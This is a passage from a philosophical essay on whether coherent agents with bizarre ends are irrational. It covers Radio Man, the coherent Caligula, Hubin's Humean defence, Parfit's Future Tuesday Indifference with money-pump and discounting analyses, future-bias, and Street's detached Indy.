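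In an example published in 1993, Warren Quinn imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He does not want to hear music, news or anything else. Other philosophers call this character Radio Man. Many theories treat a desire as simply a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, and Radio Man's state does this. He will enter a room if he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes someone has wired them to explosives. Quinn used the case to show that such a state may explain an act without making it sensible. Smithies and Weiss defend this verdict in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*.

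### Starving to stay thin

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), imagined a coherent anorexic who would rather starve to death than have a figure plump enough to keep her alive. Unlike many people who actually have anorexia, she doesn't misjudge the size of her body or want other things that starvation puts out of reach. Gibbard held that to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. Someone who calls her starvation irrational therefore disagrees with her by accepting norms that forbid starving for the sake of one's figure, which her own norms permit. The critic need not think that she has contradicted herself or got a fact wrong.

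If she wanted to be thin for as many years as possible, starving to death would defeat her purpose. She is coherent only if avoiding a fuller figure matters more to her than staying alive. Preferring death to the loss of something else is not incoherent, since people knowingly die for their children or their country. Her choice seems wrong because thinness is not worth dying for, which is a judgement about the worth of her end.

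### The coherent Caligula

In *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) imagined an ideally coherent version of the emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. Gibbard was answering Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian who tries to derive morality from what consistency in an agent's own willing requires. Critics have since used Caligula against constructivists in general. According to *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, they object that constructivism gives people too many reasons, such as a reason for Caligula to torture, and too few, since someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child, even if he could do it without sacrificing anything, may have none. Street accepts that Caligula has reason to torture.

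The historical Caligula would be a poor example of a coherent agent. He presumably wanted to stay alive, and his own guards murdered him after less than four years in power. To make him ideally coherent, we have to stipulate at least the following.

- He has full information and can picture vividly what his victims feel.
- He wants suffering for its own sake, and not as revenge or as a way of keeping order.
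- He has no hidden sympathy. A secret tenderness for his victims would conflict with his aim, and after reflection the tenderness might win.
- He does not want to justify himself to others. If he did, he would be trying to meet a standard that his victims could reasonably accept, and he could not meet it.
- He accepts no principle that condemns him. He may hate being in pain, but he must not believe that pain is bad whoever feels it.
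- He pursues his aim efficiently. He must not kill in a rage a prisoner who could have suffered for another ten years.

The last condition makes the emperor rather unlike the tyrants of popular history. He would look after his health, flatter his allies and probably keep his cruelty secret, because he could not torture anyone if he were murdered. Perhaps no human being has ever met all six conditions, but the question is only whether such an agent is possible, and the conditions do not obviously contradict one another. A Kantian who denies that he is possible will probably attack the fifth condition, by arguing that anyone who values anything must accept some principle that protects other people.

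### Why the harmless cases matter

Only Caligula's case brings coherence into conflict with moral conviction. The grass counter, the person who wants mud and the person who turns on radios wrong nobody. The anorexic may cause her family great grief, but her case would be just as puzzling if she had no family. It may be surprising if these people are rational, but it would not threaten any belief about how people should treat one another. Caligula's being rational would threaten the common belief that moral requirements give everyone strong reasons, and that anyone who reasons well enough will recognise them.

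The harmless cases help because horror at Caligula makes it hard to judge his reasoning. Someone who calls him irrational may have noticed a flaw in his thinking, or may simply be using the strongest word of condemnation available. A man who counts grass horrifies nobody, so a person who still finds him irrational has a non-moral reason to doubt that coherence is enough for rationality. A person who finds the grass counter merely odd but calls Caligula irrational needs to explain the difference. She cannot just say that Caligula's end is strange or that he can give no further reason for it, since both are also true of the grass counter.

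The harmless cases also bear on whether anything can be an end. If nobody could want a saucer of mud for no reason, then some things cannot be ends, and a description of an agent with a bizarre end may not describe an end at all. Descriptions of Caligula could fail in the same way.

### Can someone want what he sees no good in?

Gosling sets out Anscombe's argument in *Desirability Characterisations*. Anscombe considers only what people pursue for a reason, which excludes idle wishes and whims such as sticking one's tongue out at one's hostess. Suppose a farmer tells us he is going to market to buy a Jersey cow. We ask what good that is, and he says that any farm like his could do with one. It would be absurd to then ask why he wants something he could do with. His answer gives what Anscombe calls a desirability characterisation, a description that presents a thing as good in some particular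 way. She allows many of these, including that something is pleasant or healthy, but holds that reasoning about what to do must start from one of them.

*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) discusses a passage in which Anscombe writes that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He can be wrong about whether the thing has the good feature, but the feature must really be a form of good. Someone who wants mud because he expects it to smell delicious meets this condition even if the mud stinks, but someone who wants mud for no further reason does not.

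Gosling objects with the case of a man on holiday looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. If asked what good breakfast is, the man may be surprised, because he has never thought about it. He can come up with answers, such as that it keeps him going through the morning, but he did not have these in mind when he set out. He has still reasoned from an end to a means. Gosling grants that this is not a prime example of rationality, since the man has not considered his end, but doubts that it shows any defect in him. Gosling adds that breakfast might be a considered priority for someone else, who would be scandalised by the question and have no answer to it. The grass counter could resemble this second person, having thought about his life and put counting first.

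Gosling's examples weaken Anscombe's argument as a limit on what people can want. But even if her limit holds, it does little to exclude Caligula. She thinks that the line Milton gives to Satan, "Evil be thou my good", can make sense if the speaker can say what good he finds in evil, such as the freedom of a will that submits to nobody. Caligula can say that he finds suffering delightful, and anyone would count pleasure as a good. His delight need not make suffering a mere means to pleasure, since people who love music for its own sake also delight in it. Anscombe's test, which Caligula passes and the man with the mud fails, therefore has more to do with how familiar an end is than with how bad it is.

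Quinn's challenge is about reasons. He writes that a disposition to head in some direction cannot by itself make it rational to go there, and that he would need to think it leads to something good or away from something bad. T. M. Scanlon agrees that this thought is what Radio Man lacks, since Radio Man sees nothing good about a radio being on.

Smithies and Weiss reach the same verdict on Radio Man but explain it differently. They hold that a reason bears on whether someone acts rationally only if he could reasonably conclude on reflection that he has it. When Radio Man reflects, he finds that he does not enjoy turning on radios and that nobody benefits. He can discover his disposition to turn them on only by observing his own behavior. So he should conclude that he has no reason to do it.

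In their view, Quinn's Radio Man lacks a feeling, not a thought. Someone who felt attracted to turning on radios for its own sake would have some reason to do it, even if he knew that it had no value. They distinguish attraction from compulsion. An irresistible urge to vomit makes vomiting feel inevitable but not appealing, so it provides no reason. They accept that a man who is attracted to drinking a can of paint has some reason to drink it, though the prospect of being sick normally outweighs that reason. Many philosophers will think this is too generous, but the account explains why Radio Man is much less baffling if we add enjoyment to the example.

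Radio Man as Quinn describes him is therefore a poor example of a coherent eccentric. For Street, valuing an end involves seeing some reason to take the necessary means. Radio Man goes through doors to reach radios, but he sees no reason to do so, and so he does not value having the radios on. The grass counter, the anorexic and Caligula do value their ends. Caligula is attracted to suffering, which is the feeling that Smithies and Weiss require, and he may well also think it good, which is the thought that Quinn mentions. To exclude him, a critic would have to require that the thought be true, and Caligula would then fail because he was wrong about what is good, not because he lacked a genuine end.

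### Hubin's reply

Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, gives the fullest defence of the Humean position against these examples. He discusses basic desires, which are desires that no other desire motivates, however they were acquired. For example, a person who has come to associate turning on taps with cool drinks might end up with a basic desire to turn on taps. Hubin argues that no basic desire could be "rationally impotent", meaning irrational in a way that stops it from counting in favour of acts that would satisfy it. He sets aside desires that are logically impossible to satisfy, as well as any effects a desire has on the person's other aims.

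Hubin does not rely on Hume's claim that only what represents the world can be contrary to reason, because he thinks it is false. A gambler may know that each spin of a wheel is independent of the last, care only about winning, and still bet as though the spins were connected. His betting is irrational although he has no irrational belief. Hubin also accepts that people can have reason to get rid of a basic desire that frustrates their other desires. If the anorexic also longed to see her children grow up, he could criticise her on that ground, but her desire to be thin would still give her some reason to starve herself.

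Hubin then answers three opponents. Richard Brandt held that a desire is irrational if it would not survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. Hubin imagines wanting tripe for dinner. If he vividly pictured where tripe comes from, he might lose the desire, but that would show only that he was squeamish, not that he has a reason to order something else now. He objects that Brandt's test shows only whether a desire *would* survive, when what matters is whether it *should*. The same objection applies to Caligula. Even if vivid images of his victims' pain would end his cruelty, contrary to the stipulation that he already has full information, Hubin would still ask whether they gave him a reason to stop or merely disgusted him.

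The second opponent, Richard Norman, used Anscombe's mud to argue that wants nobody can make intelligible give no reasons for acting. Hubin calls the person who wants the mud Scarlet and considers three things Norman could mean. First, it may be unclear what Scarlet wants, since owning a saucer of mud is different from holding one. She could settle this by saying that she wants to keep this saucer with her always. Second, we may be unable to sympathise with her. We would understand her better if she told us that the mud came from her family's land and reminded her of home, but Hubin thinks our failure to understand her does not show that she has no reason to hold the saucer. Third, she may have no further reason for wanting the mud. Hubin replies that this is true of every basic desire, including the desire to avoid pain. Biology can explain why almost everyone has that desire, but explaining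 it does not justify it.

The last of these replies is the weakest, because it assumes what objectivists deny. If the nature of pain gives people a reason to want to avoid it, and nothing comparable supports wanting mud, then only the first desire has a reason behind it. Hubin argues that the Humean view is plausible enough that its critics must first produce a theory of what makes some basic desires irrational, and that the theories he examines fail, but he does not refute the objectivist view.

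Parfit, the third opponent, charges that indifference to future Tuesdays is arbitrary. Hubin answers that a critic must show that rationality requires us to accept the standard by which it is arbitrary. He applies the same test to standards of worth. He grants that some things are morally desirable in themselves, but notes that one can always construct a standard that condemns a given set of desires. So the fact that morality condemns Caligula's desires does not by itself show that they are irrational. Even if there were a single true standard of worth, Hubin would prefer to call a desire that violated it mistaken rather than irrational, just as a well-supported belief can be false without being irrational. He admits that this may be a quibble over words.

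Hubin's conclusion may not commit him to saying that Radio Man has a reason to turn on radios. He remarks that "intrinsic valuing" may be a better name than "desire" for the states he has in mind, since passing desires unconnected with anything we value may give no reasons. Shemmer describes a Humean view with a similar restriction, on which a desire gives reasons only if the person wants the thing for its own sake, is fully informed, and endorses the desire after deliberating. One way to endorse a desire is to adopt a policy of treating it as a reason. Radio Man has no such policy, so on this view, as on Quinn's, he has no reason to turn on radios. If he adopted one and met the other conditions, the view's defenders would probably say that he had a reason, and Quinn's supporters would disagree. James Lenman, for one, is not persuaded that wanting a saucer of mud could never belong to a coherent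 set of desires that gives a person reasons. Shemmer concludes that these examples do little to advance the debate, because each side trusts its own intuitions.

Jonathan Dancy argues, without relying on such examples, that desires never give reasons for acting. Suppose that the grass counter's desire gives him a reason to count but no reason to keep the desire. Then it would not be irrational for him to wish the desire away, and the reason to count would disappear with it. But other things being equal, it is irrational to wish away a reason that one knows one has. So a desire that gives a reason for acting must also come with a reason for keeping the desire. Dancy thinks that a desire cannot supply this second reason itself. Shemmer accepts every premise except this last one, for which he finds no argument in Dancy. A Humean who follows Shemmer must say that the grass counter has a reason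 to go on loving counting. She must also say that Caligula, if he endorses his cruelty, has a reason to stay cruel, and so a reason to refuse a drug that would make him kind.

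## Future Tuesday Indifference and the charge that it is irrational

The grass counter and the man who wants a saucer of mud pursue things that hardly anyone else wants. The man with Future Tuesday Indifference has a more ordinary aim, a pleasant life without much pain, and most of his choices look sensible. But he does not care about any pleasure or pain he will feel on a future Tuesday.

### The case

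Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a hedonist who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him, so he would suffer during the operation as anyone would.

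The man makes none of the mistakes that might explain his choice. He knows that the operation will hurt far more on Tuesday and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. He agrees that it will be just as much him who suffers then. He has no other belief that might justify ignoring Tuesday's pain, and Parfit calls his indifference "a bare fact".

The criticism concerns the man's preference about which pains to undergo, not what he finds painful. Some people love cold showers, and some can't bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. Parfit holds that likes and dislikes of this kind cannot be irrational. A preference about which pains to undergo can be, though even preferring the worse of two pains may make sense if someone wants to do penance or toughen himself, or believes that suffering brings wisdom. The Tuesday man has no such purpose. Parfit uses "irrational"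 to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree, so the charge is milder than it sounds.

### The argument

The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. The man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday only because the agony will be on a Tuesday.
2. The day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, so the line he draws between Tuesdays and other days matches no difference between the pains themselves.
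3. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains because of a line that matches no difference between them.
4. So his preference is irrational.
5. His preference does not rest on a false belief or serve any further end. So some final preferences are irrational in themselves.

The first step is true because of how the case is described, and the second is hard to dispute, but a follower of Hume will reject the third. Parfit supports it by saying that the agony's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, and that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. The Humean can answer, as Hubin did about the saucer of mud, that no final preference has a reason behind it. She can keep that answer consistently, so she has to decide whether she is more confident in her theory or in her judgement about the case.

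Some readers will think the case too bizarre to support any judgement, so Parfit adds two that are closer to ordinary life. One man cares equally about the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Another man gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home but won't help those a mile and a quarter away. Parfit says that in all these cases the person cares less because of a property that is "purely positional" and "draws an arbitrary line".

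This diagnosis does not apply to the ruler who tortures people. Parfit grants that having no concern for others, "though deplorable, may not be irrational", but he calls an altruist whose concern stops at a mile irrational. A ruler who wants everyone to suffer, wherever they live and whatever the day, draws no arbitrary line. To show that he is irrational, one would need another claim from the same chapter, that it is irrational to want something worth avoiding. Parfit illustrates that claim with a person who simply wants to be in great pain at some future time. Extending it to a desire for other people's pain would require a further argument.

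### The choice in numbers

Suppose that on Monday the man must choose between an operation on Tuesday, which will cause 100 units of pain, and one on Wednesday, which will cause 1 unit. He multiplies each pain by a weight, which is zero for future Tuesdays and one for every other day. Assume that when Tuesday begins at midnight, its weight rises to one for the whole day, including the hours still to come.

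| When he compares them | Pain of 100 on Tuesday counts as | Pain of 1 on Wednesday counts as | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 × 100 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Tuesday |
| Tuesday, before the operation | 1 × 100 = 100 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wednesday |

On Monday his preferences satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose the utility of each outcome is the negative of its weighted pain, and he ranks gambles by their expected utility. Every gamble then has a single number, so he can compare any two, and his ranking cannot be circular. If he prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same chance of some third outcome leaves the order unchanged, as independence requires. Continuity holds because any number between two others is a weighted average of them. For example, if a Thursday operation would cause pain of 10, he is indifferent between the Wednesday operation and a gamble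 with a 90 per cent chance of Tuesday's and a 10 per cent chance of Thursday's, since both have an expected utility of −1.

The same is true on Tuesday, with different weights. By this test, he is as coherent on each day as someone who cares about every day equally.

### Paying twice

But his preference reverses at midnight, and a dealer can profit from this. Suppose the hospital has booked him in for Wednesday, and he minds losing £1 as much as pain of 0.1. On Monday the dealer offers to move the operation to Tuesday for £1. He accepts, because losing £1 counts as 0.1 and Wednesday's pain counts as 1. Early on Tuesday the dealer offers to move the operation back for another £1. He now faces pain of 100, so he pays. He ends up with his original Wednesday operation and is £2 poorer.

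The example assumes that he will pay something to get what he prefers. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends this assumption by arguing that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so should be willing to give up at least a tiny amount for it.

He could protect himself by backward induction, which means working out what he will do at the last choice and reasoning back to the first. If he realises on Monday that he will pay to undo the change on Tuesday, he can see that accepting the first offer will leave him with the Wednesday operation and without his £2, so he refuses. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* discusses schemes that exploit even people who reason in this way. But those schemes are aimed at people with circular preferences, and the Tuesday man's preferences are never circular at any one time. *Money pump with foresight* also questions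 whether being open to exploitation proves that someone is irrational.

The pain this man could suffer matters more than the £2 he could lose. Suppose that on Monday the dealer offers, for £1, to move the operation to Tuesday under a contract that forbids any further change. Foresight no longer gives the man a reason to refuse, since he will get exactly what he now wants. He pays only once, so he is not money-pumped, but he suffers pain of 100 instead of 1. He would have been better off paying twice and having the operation moved back.

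### Is he incoherent or only divided over time?

The man with Future Tuesday Indifference might be described as a Monday self and a Tuesday self who want different things. Each self is coherent, and the man's losses come from the conflict between them. Similarly, two people who share a house might take turns paying an engineer, one to raise the thermostat and the other to lower it. The household loses money, but neither person need be irrational.

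The comparison is imperfect because the Tuesday man accepts that he is one person throughout. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, argues that prudence therefore requires him to settle on a way of trading pleasures and pains for other goods that he can go on approving of. Money he spends now is money he will not have later, and his later self is just as much him. The requirement still allows him to change his mind, since Dougherty thinks a ban on doing so would be far too strong when people change their preferences blamelessly all the time. But the Tuesday man learns nothing at midnight and has no change of heart about pain. He knows on Monday precisely how he will feel on Tuesday, and the same reversal happens every week.

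If Dougherty is right, the man breaks a requirement of rationality that applies across time. Some philosophers, including Sarah Moss and Brian Hedden, have criticised the idea that such requirements exist. On their view, his reversals are inconvenient but not incoherent. Parfit's argument does not depend on who is right, because Parfit condemns the preference the man has on Monday, before anything has reversed.

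### The timeless version

The conflict disappears if the man gives no weight to pain on any Tuesday, even while he is feeling it. On Monday he chooses the agony, as before. On Tuesday the dealer offers to replace it with pain of 1 on Wednesday, and he refuses, because the agony still counts as zero and Wednesday's pain counts as 1. He never reverses his choice, so he never pays to undo it.

In *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, Callender (2022) observes that the original example concerns future Tuesdays, not Tuesdays as such, and mentions a "tenseless version" of it. He compares preferences tied to the calendar with a case from the economist Robert Strotz, in which someone wants champagne on his birthday and values it much less afterwards. That person can make a plan and stick to it. A man who is indifferent to pain on any Tuesday, whether past, present or future, can do the same, so the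 charge of inconsistency over time fails. The argument from arbitrariness still applies to him as it did to the man in the original example, because the day of the week makes no difference to the pain.

But if he doesn't mind what he feels on Tuesdays, it is doubtful that he is in agony, and choosing to feel it may not be irrational. Perhaps instead he hates the pain as much as anyone would but gives it no weight when he decides what to do. Parfit's *Rationality and Time* draws a similar distinction between minding a pain while it lasts and the concern that governs decisions about when to have it and for how long. But a man who screams with pain and will not accept a pinprick tomorrow to end it is harder to understand than one who ignores pain he will feel next week. The timeless version is more consistent, but it is less certain that the pain in it deserves the number 100.

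### Caring less about the distant future

Most people care less about pains that are further off. Parfit calls this the bias towards the near and imagines a man with this bias, Proximus, who knows the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't regret his bias. Proximus often puts off a mild pain knowing that the delay will make it much worse. If a critic says he is choosing what he knows to be worse, he can reply that he considers both how bad a pain will be and how soon it will come.

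The best objection to Proximus is that a pain further in the future will hurt just as much. This closely resembles the second step of the argument about Tuesdays. But Parfit points out that one of Proximus's main critics, the Self-interest theorist, cannot use this objection. He believes that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, so he cares less about a pain if someone else will feel it, even though it will hurt just as much. If a distinction is arbitrary whenever it matches no difference in how pains feel, the distinction between oneself and other people is arbitrary too.

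Preference reversals do not show that every form of near bias is irrational either. Callender reports that economists accept exponential discounting as rational. In this form of near bias, each additional day of delay reduces a person's concern by the same proportion. Strotz showed in 1955 that people who discount exponentially never reverse their preferences merely because time has passed, but people who discount in other ways may.

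Someone whose concern for pain halves with every year of delay would count pain of 100 in ten years as 100 divided by 1,024, or about 0.1, so he would prefer it to pain of 1 today. He would have made the same choice five years ago, because both figures would have been divided by a further 32. His preference is stable over time, but his trade is as bad as the Tuesday man's.

People mostly do not discount like this. Their concern falls steeply over short delays and then levels off, a pattern often called hyperbolic discounting. Callender gives the example of someone who hates cleaning the gutters. Doing it today seems twice as bad as doing it tomorrow, but doing it in 365 days seems only 1.003 times as bad as doing it in 366. A year later, those two days are today and tomorrow, and doing it on the first seems twice as bad again. Parfit describes deciding to wrench a plaster off his leg in five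 minutes' time, then easing it off hair by hair when the moment comes.

Callender separates three conditions that preferences about dated outcomes may meet.

- Stationarity: at any one time, adding the same delay to two outcomes does not change which the person prefers.
- Consistency: the person's preference between two dated outcomes does not change as time passes.
- Invariance: moving both outcomes and the moment of choice along the calendar by the same amount changes nothing.

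Any two of these imply the third. They distinguish the cases as follows.

| | Stationarity | Consistency | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic discounter | No | No | Yes |
| Original Tuesday man | No | No | No |
| Timeless Tuesday man | No | Yes | No |

Consistency over time therefore cannot be what separates the ordinary attitude from the crazy one, since the timeless Tuesday man's preferences are consistent over time and hyperbolic discounters' are not. The Tuesday man does fail invariance, because he cares about a calendar date for its own sake. But Callender reports that in the few studies that tested people's preferences at two different times, many people failed it too. Someone who liked getting presents on a certain date would also fail it, and few would call that irrational. Callender remarks that whether to object to such preferences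 depends less on one's view of time than on how Humean one is about preferences in general.

### Preferring pains to be past

The other common bias favours pains that are already over. In an example from Parfit, a patient wakes in hospital unable to remember the previous day. The nurse knows that he either had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his position would hope that they had already had the ten hours, even though this would mean more pain in their lives overall. They would also rather have had five hours of pain with none to come than two hours with one more to come, even if they could remember yesterday's suffering.

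One defence of caring less about past pain is that nobody can change the past. Parfit replies that a prisoner who is certain to be tortured this afternoon cannot change that either, yet he does not regard the torture as if it were already over. Another defence is that time passes, so future pain is approaching while past pain is receding. If that made past pain unimportant, it should do so whoever suffered. Parfit imagines an exile who hears that his dying mother faces months of pain, and learns the next day that the months have already passed and she is dead. He would hardly be relieved. Yet most people are completely indifferent to their own past agony, if the memory isn't itself painful.

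Some evidence also counts against the appeal to passage as an explanation of why people prefer pains to be past. *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* reports an experiment in which American participants imagined being astronauts who could not remember whether the ship had served them a certain meal yesterday or would serve it tomorrow. The meal was either their favourite or the one they most disliked, and the story said either that time objectively passes or that it does not. Among those with the disliked meal, 79 per cent wanted it to be in the past if time passed in the story, and 63 per cent if it did not. Participants' beliefs about time in the real world made no detectable difference. An unpleasant meal is much milder than surgery without anaesthetic, and the researchers excluded 433 of the 694 participants for not finishing or for failing checks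 on attention and comprehension, which left 261. Still, most people with the disliked meal preferred it to be past even when the story said that time does not pass, which removed the supposed justification for the preference.

Dougherty argues that the preference is irrational because of how it leads people to act. In his example, Victoria regards five hours of past pain as no worse than one hour of future pain, and discounts past pleasure at the same rate. She decides that her fair share of clearing litter from a riverbank is five unpleasant hours. Once she has done them, they count for only one hour to her, so she reluctantly goes back to work. That evening she eats at a restaurant that asks guests to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. She values 50 minutes of pleasure at $50 before the meal but at only $10 afterwards, so she pays $10.

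Dougherty thinks an agent should have a fixed rate of exchange between pleasure and money, and that this rules out preferring pleasures to be in the future. Suppose a minute of enjoying a meal is worth a dollar to her, whether past or future. Then she is indifferent between having had the minute and keeping the dollar, and between keeping the dollar and having the minute still to come. Transitivity requires her to be indifferent between the past minute and the future one, but someone biased towards the future prefers the future one.

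The original Tuesday man's rate of exchange varies far more than Victoria's. At £1 for every 0.1 of pain, he would pay nothing on Monday to avoid the agony and up to £1,000 on Tuesday. The timeless man's rate never changes, because he always values relief from Tuesday pain at nothing. Dougherty also claims that the rate should reflect the intrinsic value of the experience, which would make the timeless man irrational. This requires more than consistency, because it specifies what a preference ought to track, and a Humean will reject it for the same reason that she rejects the third step of the argument about Tuesdays.

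Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, argues that preferring pain to be in the past is neither rational nor irrational. To assess a preference between two experiences, a person must be able to represent both in a way that shows how pleasant or painful they are. Phillips holds that this requires imagining them from the inside, and so as happening now. But someone with this bias prefers an experience because it is past, so she must also represent it as past. No coherent representation can present one experience as both past and present, so the preference cannot be rationally assessed. If so, one can condemn Proximus without explaining why relief at past pain is any better.

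The weak point is the demand for a single representation. A patient can imagine what ten hours of surgery is like and then separately judge that the ten hours are over. It is unclear why he must do both in one act of imagination before anyone can assess his preference. If the demand were sound, it might also shield the Tuesday man's indifference from criticism, because he has to think of his agony as future while imagining it as present. Phillips holds that near bias need not involve such representations and can be a matter of what people choose. On that view, the Tuesday man would presumably remain open to criticism, because he also reveals his indifference in his choices.

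### What becomes of the charge of arbitrariness

Preferring pain to be in the past has both features that were supposed to make Tuesday indifference irrational. It draws a sharp line based only on the pain's position in time, since people who dread an hour of agony this afternoon may not mind at all about ten hours of it yesterday. That line also matches no difference in how the pains feel. If the third step of the argument is true as stated, relief that an ordeal is over is irrational too.

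Some philosophers accept something close to this conclusion. *Temporal Neutrality* (2007), a blog post, holds that mere differences in timing have no rational significance, and defends this view against the comparisons with other biases. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit doubts that anything could justify the bias towards the future, even if time really passes. He describes indifference to future Tuesdays as like the bias towards the near but "more obviously arbitrary". On this view, the Tuesday man has an extreme form of a fault that nearly everyone shares. The conclusion is easier to accept if "irrational" means only "open to criticism", but it still implies that the patient who hopes his ten hours are behind him is making a mistake.

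Others will be more confident that the patient is making no mistake than they are in any principle about timing. They then need to explain why the past differs from Tuesdays. They may well be right that it does, but nobody has found a justification that most people accept, so they cannot also hold that a preference is irrational whenever the person who has it cannot justify it. They have to judge directly that being past is worth caring about and being on a Tuesday is not. Broome needed the same kind of judgement to limit which differences between outcomes can justify a preference.

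One could resist the comparison by denying that ordinary biases are purely about time. People often prefer a reward now for the good reason that a later one may never arrive. *Pure and Impure Time Preferences* goes further and argues that the kind of agent who makes decisions has no pure time preferences. This may be true of much everyday impatience, but in the hospital case the only uncertainty is whether the pain is past, and the patient still prefers that it be past.

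The fact that almost everyone has the ordinary biases is only weak evidence that they are justified, because, as Parfit notes, evolution could have produced them either way. Evolution may also explain part of the contrast with Future Tuesday Indifference. No animal ever gained anything by ignoring one day in seven, so the Tuesday man's attitude is entirely foreign to us, and we may be mistaking some of its strangeness for irrationality.

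Near bias has one advantage over his attitude because it varies smoothly with distance in time, whereas he cares fully about a pain at 11:59 on Monday night and not at all about the same pain two minutes later. But the line between past and future is just as abrupt, so calling a preference arbitrary means that it draws a line in the wrong place, not just that it draws a sharp one or depends on position. A Humean can then ask what makes the place wrong if the man who draws the line does not care. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* similarly argues that the dispute over near bias depends on whether we can criticise what a preference is for.

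## Whether the indifferent agent is irrational when imagined in detail

Parfit says very little about the man who ignores future Tuesdays, so readers have to imagine the rest of his life. Many will picture someone like themselves, who dreads pain and begs for it to stop, and then add one senseless choice. Street thinks coherent eccentrics often seem irrational because we imagine them in too little detail or give them our own concerns. In her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", she considers what the man's Tuesdays would be like. According to Chappell's blog post replying to it, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street argues that the man is not so obviously irrational once we picture him vividly.

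Street needs a defence of this kind because her theory of reasons has the surprising implication that someone who can coherently and self-consciously go on not caring about Tuesday pain has no reason to avoid it (Walden 2018, *Practical Reason Not as Such*).

### A man at war with himself

Street considers two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man's preferences reverse at midnight, as they did when he paid the dealer twice. Imagining this in detail means imagining how he tries to control himself. On Monday, having booked the operation for the next day, he expects that he will try to cancel, so he hides his phone and asks a friend to drive him to the hospital whatever he says. On Tuesday he searches for the phone and pleads with the friend. Street says that the man's stages are in effect at war. The earlier stages plot to make the Tuesday stage suffer so that later stages, which they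 care about more, can avoid a smaller pain, and the Tuesday stage tries to stop them.

Chappell agrees that this complicates the example. It is almost as if a new agent took over the man's body every Tuesday, and the man's earlier stages may be doing something morally wrong by making that agent suffer against its will. A reader who recoils from the man on Monday may therefore be objecting to how he treats somebody rather than how he reasons.

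The midnight version is still useful. A man who drinks heavily on Friday, knowing he will badly regret it on Saturday, also leaves a later stage of himself to suffer for his choice, and most people would call him foolish rather than cruel. But the drinker at least enjoys his Friday, and he doesn't lose and regain a basic concern every week. Street and Chappell both have good reason to look for a version in which the indifferent man agrees with himself over time.

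### Indy

In Street's other, timeless version, the man stays indifferent even during Tuesday. She calls him Indy. Because he does not mind his pain even while he feels it, he may reach a kind of emotional calm and not suffer from it in the ordinary way. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals.

Indy goes through a period of detachment every seven days, on the days that other people call Tuesdays, because of a regular cycle in his psychology and not because he follows a rule about the calendar. A bizarre evolutionary history could explain this. Suppose that every seventh day a tide brought his ancestors both food and stinging jellyfish, and those who stayed on the beach to avoid the stings went hungry. Natural selection might then have favoured creatures who were not distressed by the stings on that day but still felt them, and so knew where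 the jellyfish were.

No real animal has this history, but the story makes Indy's indifference less baffling. It suggests that he has an unusual constitution rather than that he has made a mistake about Tuesdays, though it does not justify his indifference.

Indy's detachment also affects how he plans and remembers. On Monday he calmly books a painful operation for Tuesday, and on Wednesday he looks back on it without regret. His choice resembles that of a patient who asks the dentist to pull a tooth while the anaesthetic is still working, and few people would call that request irrational.

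### Sensation, dislike and desire

The description of Indy assumes that someone can be in pain without suffering. Kahane's *Pain, Dislike, and Experience* makes sense of this by distinguishing the sensation of pain from the dislike of it. He assumes that the sensation is neither good nor bad in itself. Suffering is the state of having the sensation and disliking it. Wanting to avoid that state is a further attitude, which a person can have long before the pain begins or long after it ends. Street calls such attitudes "meta-hedonic" because they are about one's own pleasant or unpleasant states.

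An example in *Hedonism vs Qualia Preferentism* (2009) shows that someone can like an experience without wanting to have it. An aesthete loves opera and detests Britney Spears. A mad scientist offers to rewire his tastes so that he would enjoy listening to her for hours. The aesthete knows that he would have a wonderful time, but he finds the prospect abhorrent. The man in Parfit's original example is in the opposite position, because on Monday he does not mind the prospect of the operation that he will hate on Tuesday.

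| | Feels the sensation on Tuesday | Dislikes it while it lasts | Wants beforehand to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parfit's man | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indy | Yes | No | No |

Philosophers disagree about what the dislike is. On one theory it is just a desire for the sensation to stop, and this desire need not feel like anything. Kahane replies that two people could then have exactly the same total experience while one was in agony and the other was enjoying himself. He calls this possibility "hedonic inversion" and doubts that anyone can make sense of it.

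Kahane also argues that someone who is suffering knows it, except perhaps in very unusual circumstances. People are sometimes wrong about what they want, so if suffering depended on a desire they could have without feeling it, they could suffer terribly without knowing it. Kahane thinks this is not a real possibility. He concludes that the dislike is part of the experience, and that suffering is bad because of how it feels.

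Kahane also cites a patient with a brain lesion who reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. The patient wanted to avoid it but could say nothing more about its quality, exact location or strength. He seems to have felt the unpleasantness without the usual sensation. This is only one patient, and Kahane accepts that such reports need more discussion, but the case is hard to explain if dislike is only a desire directed at a sensation.

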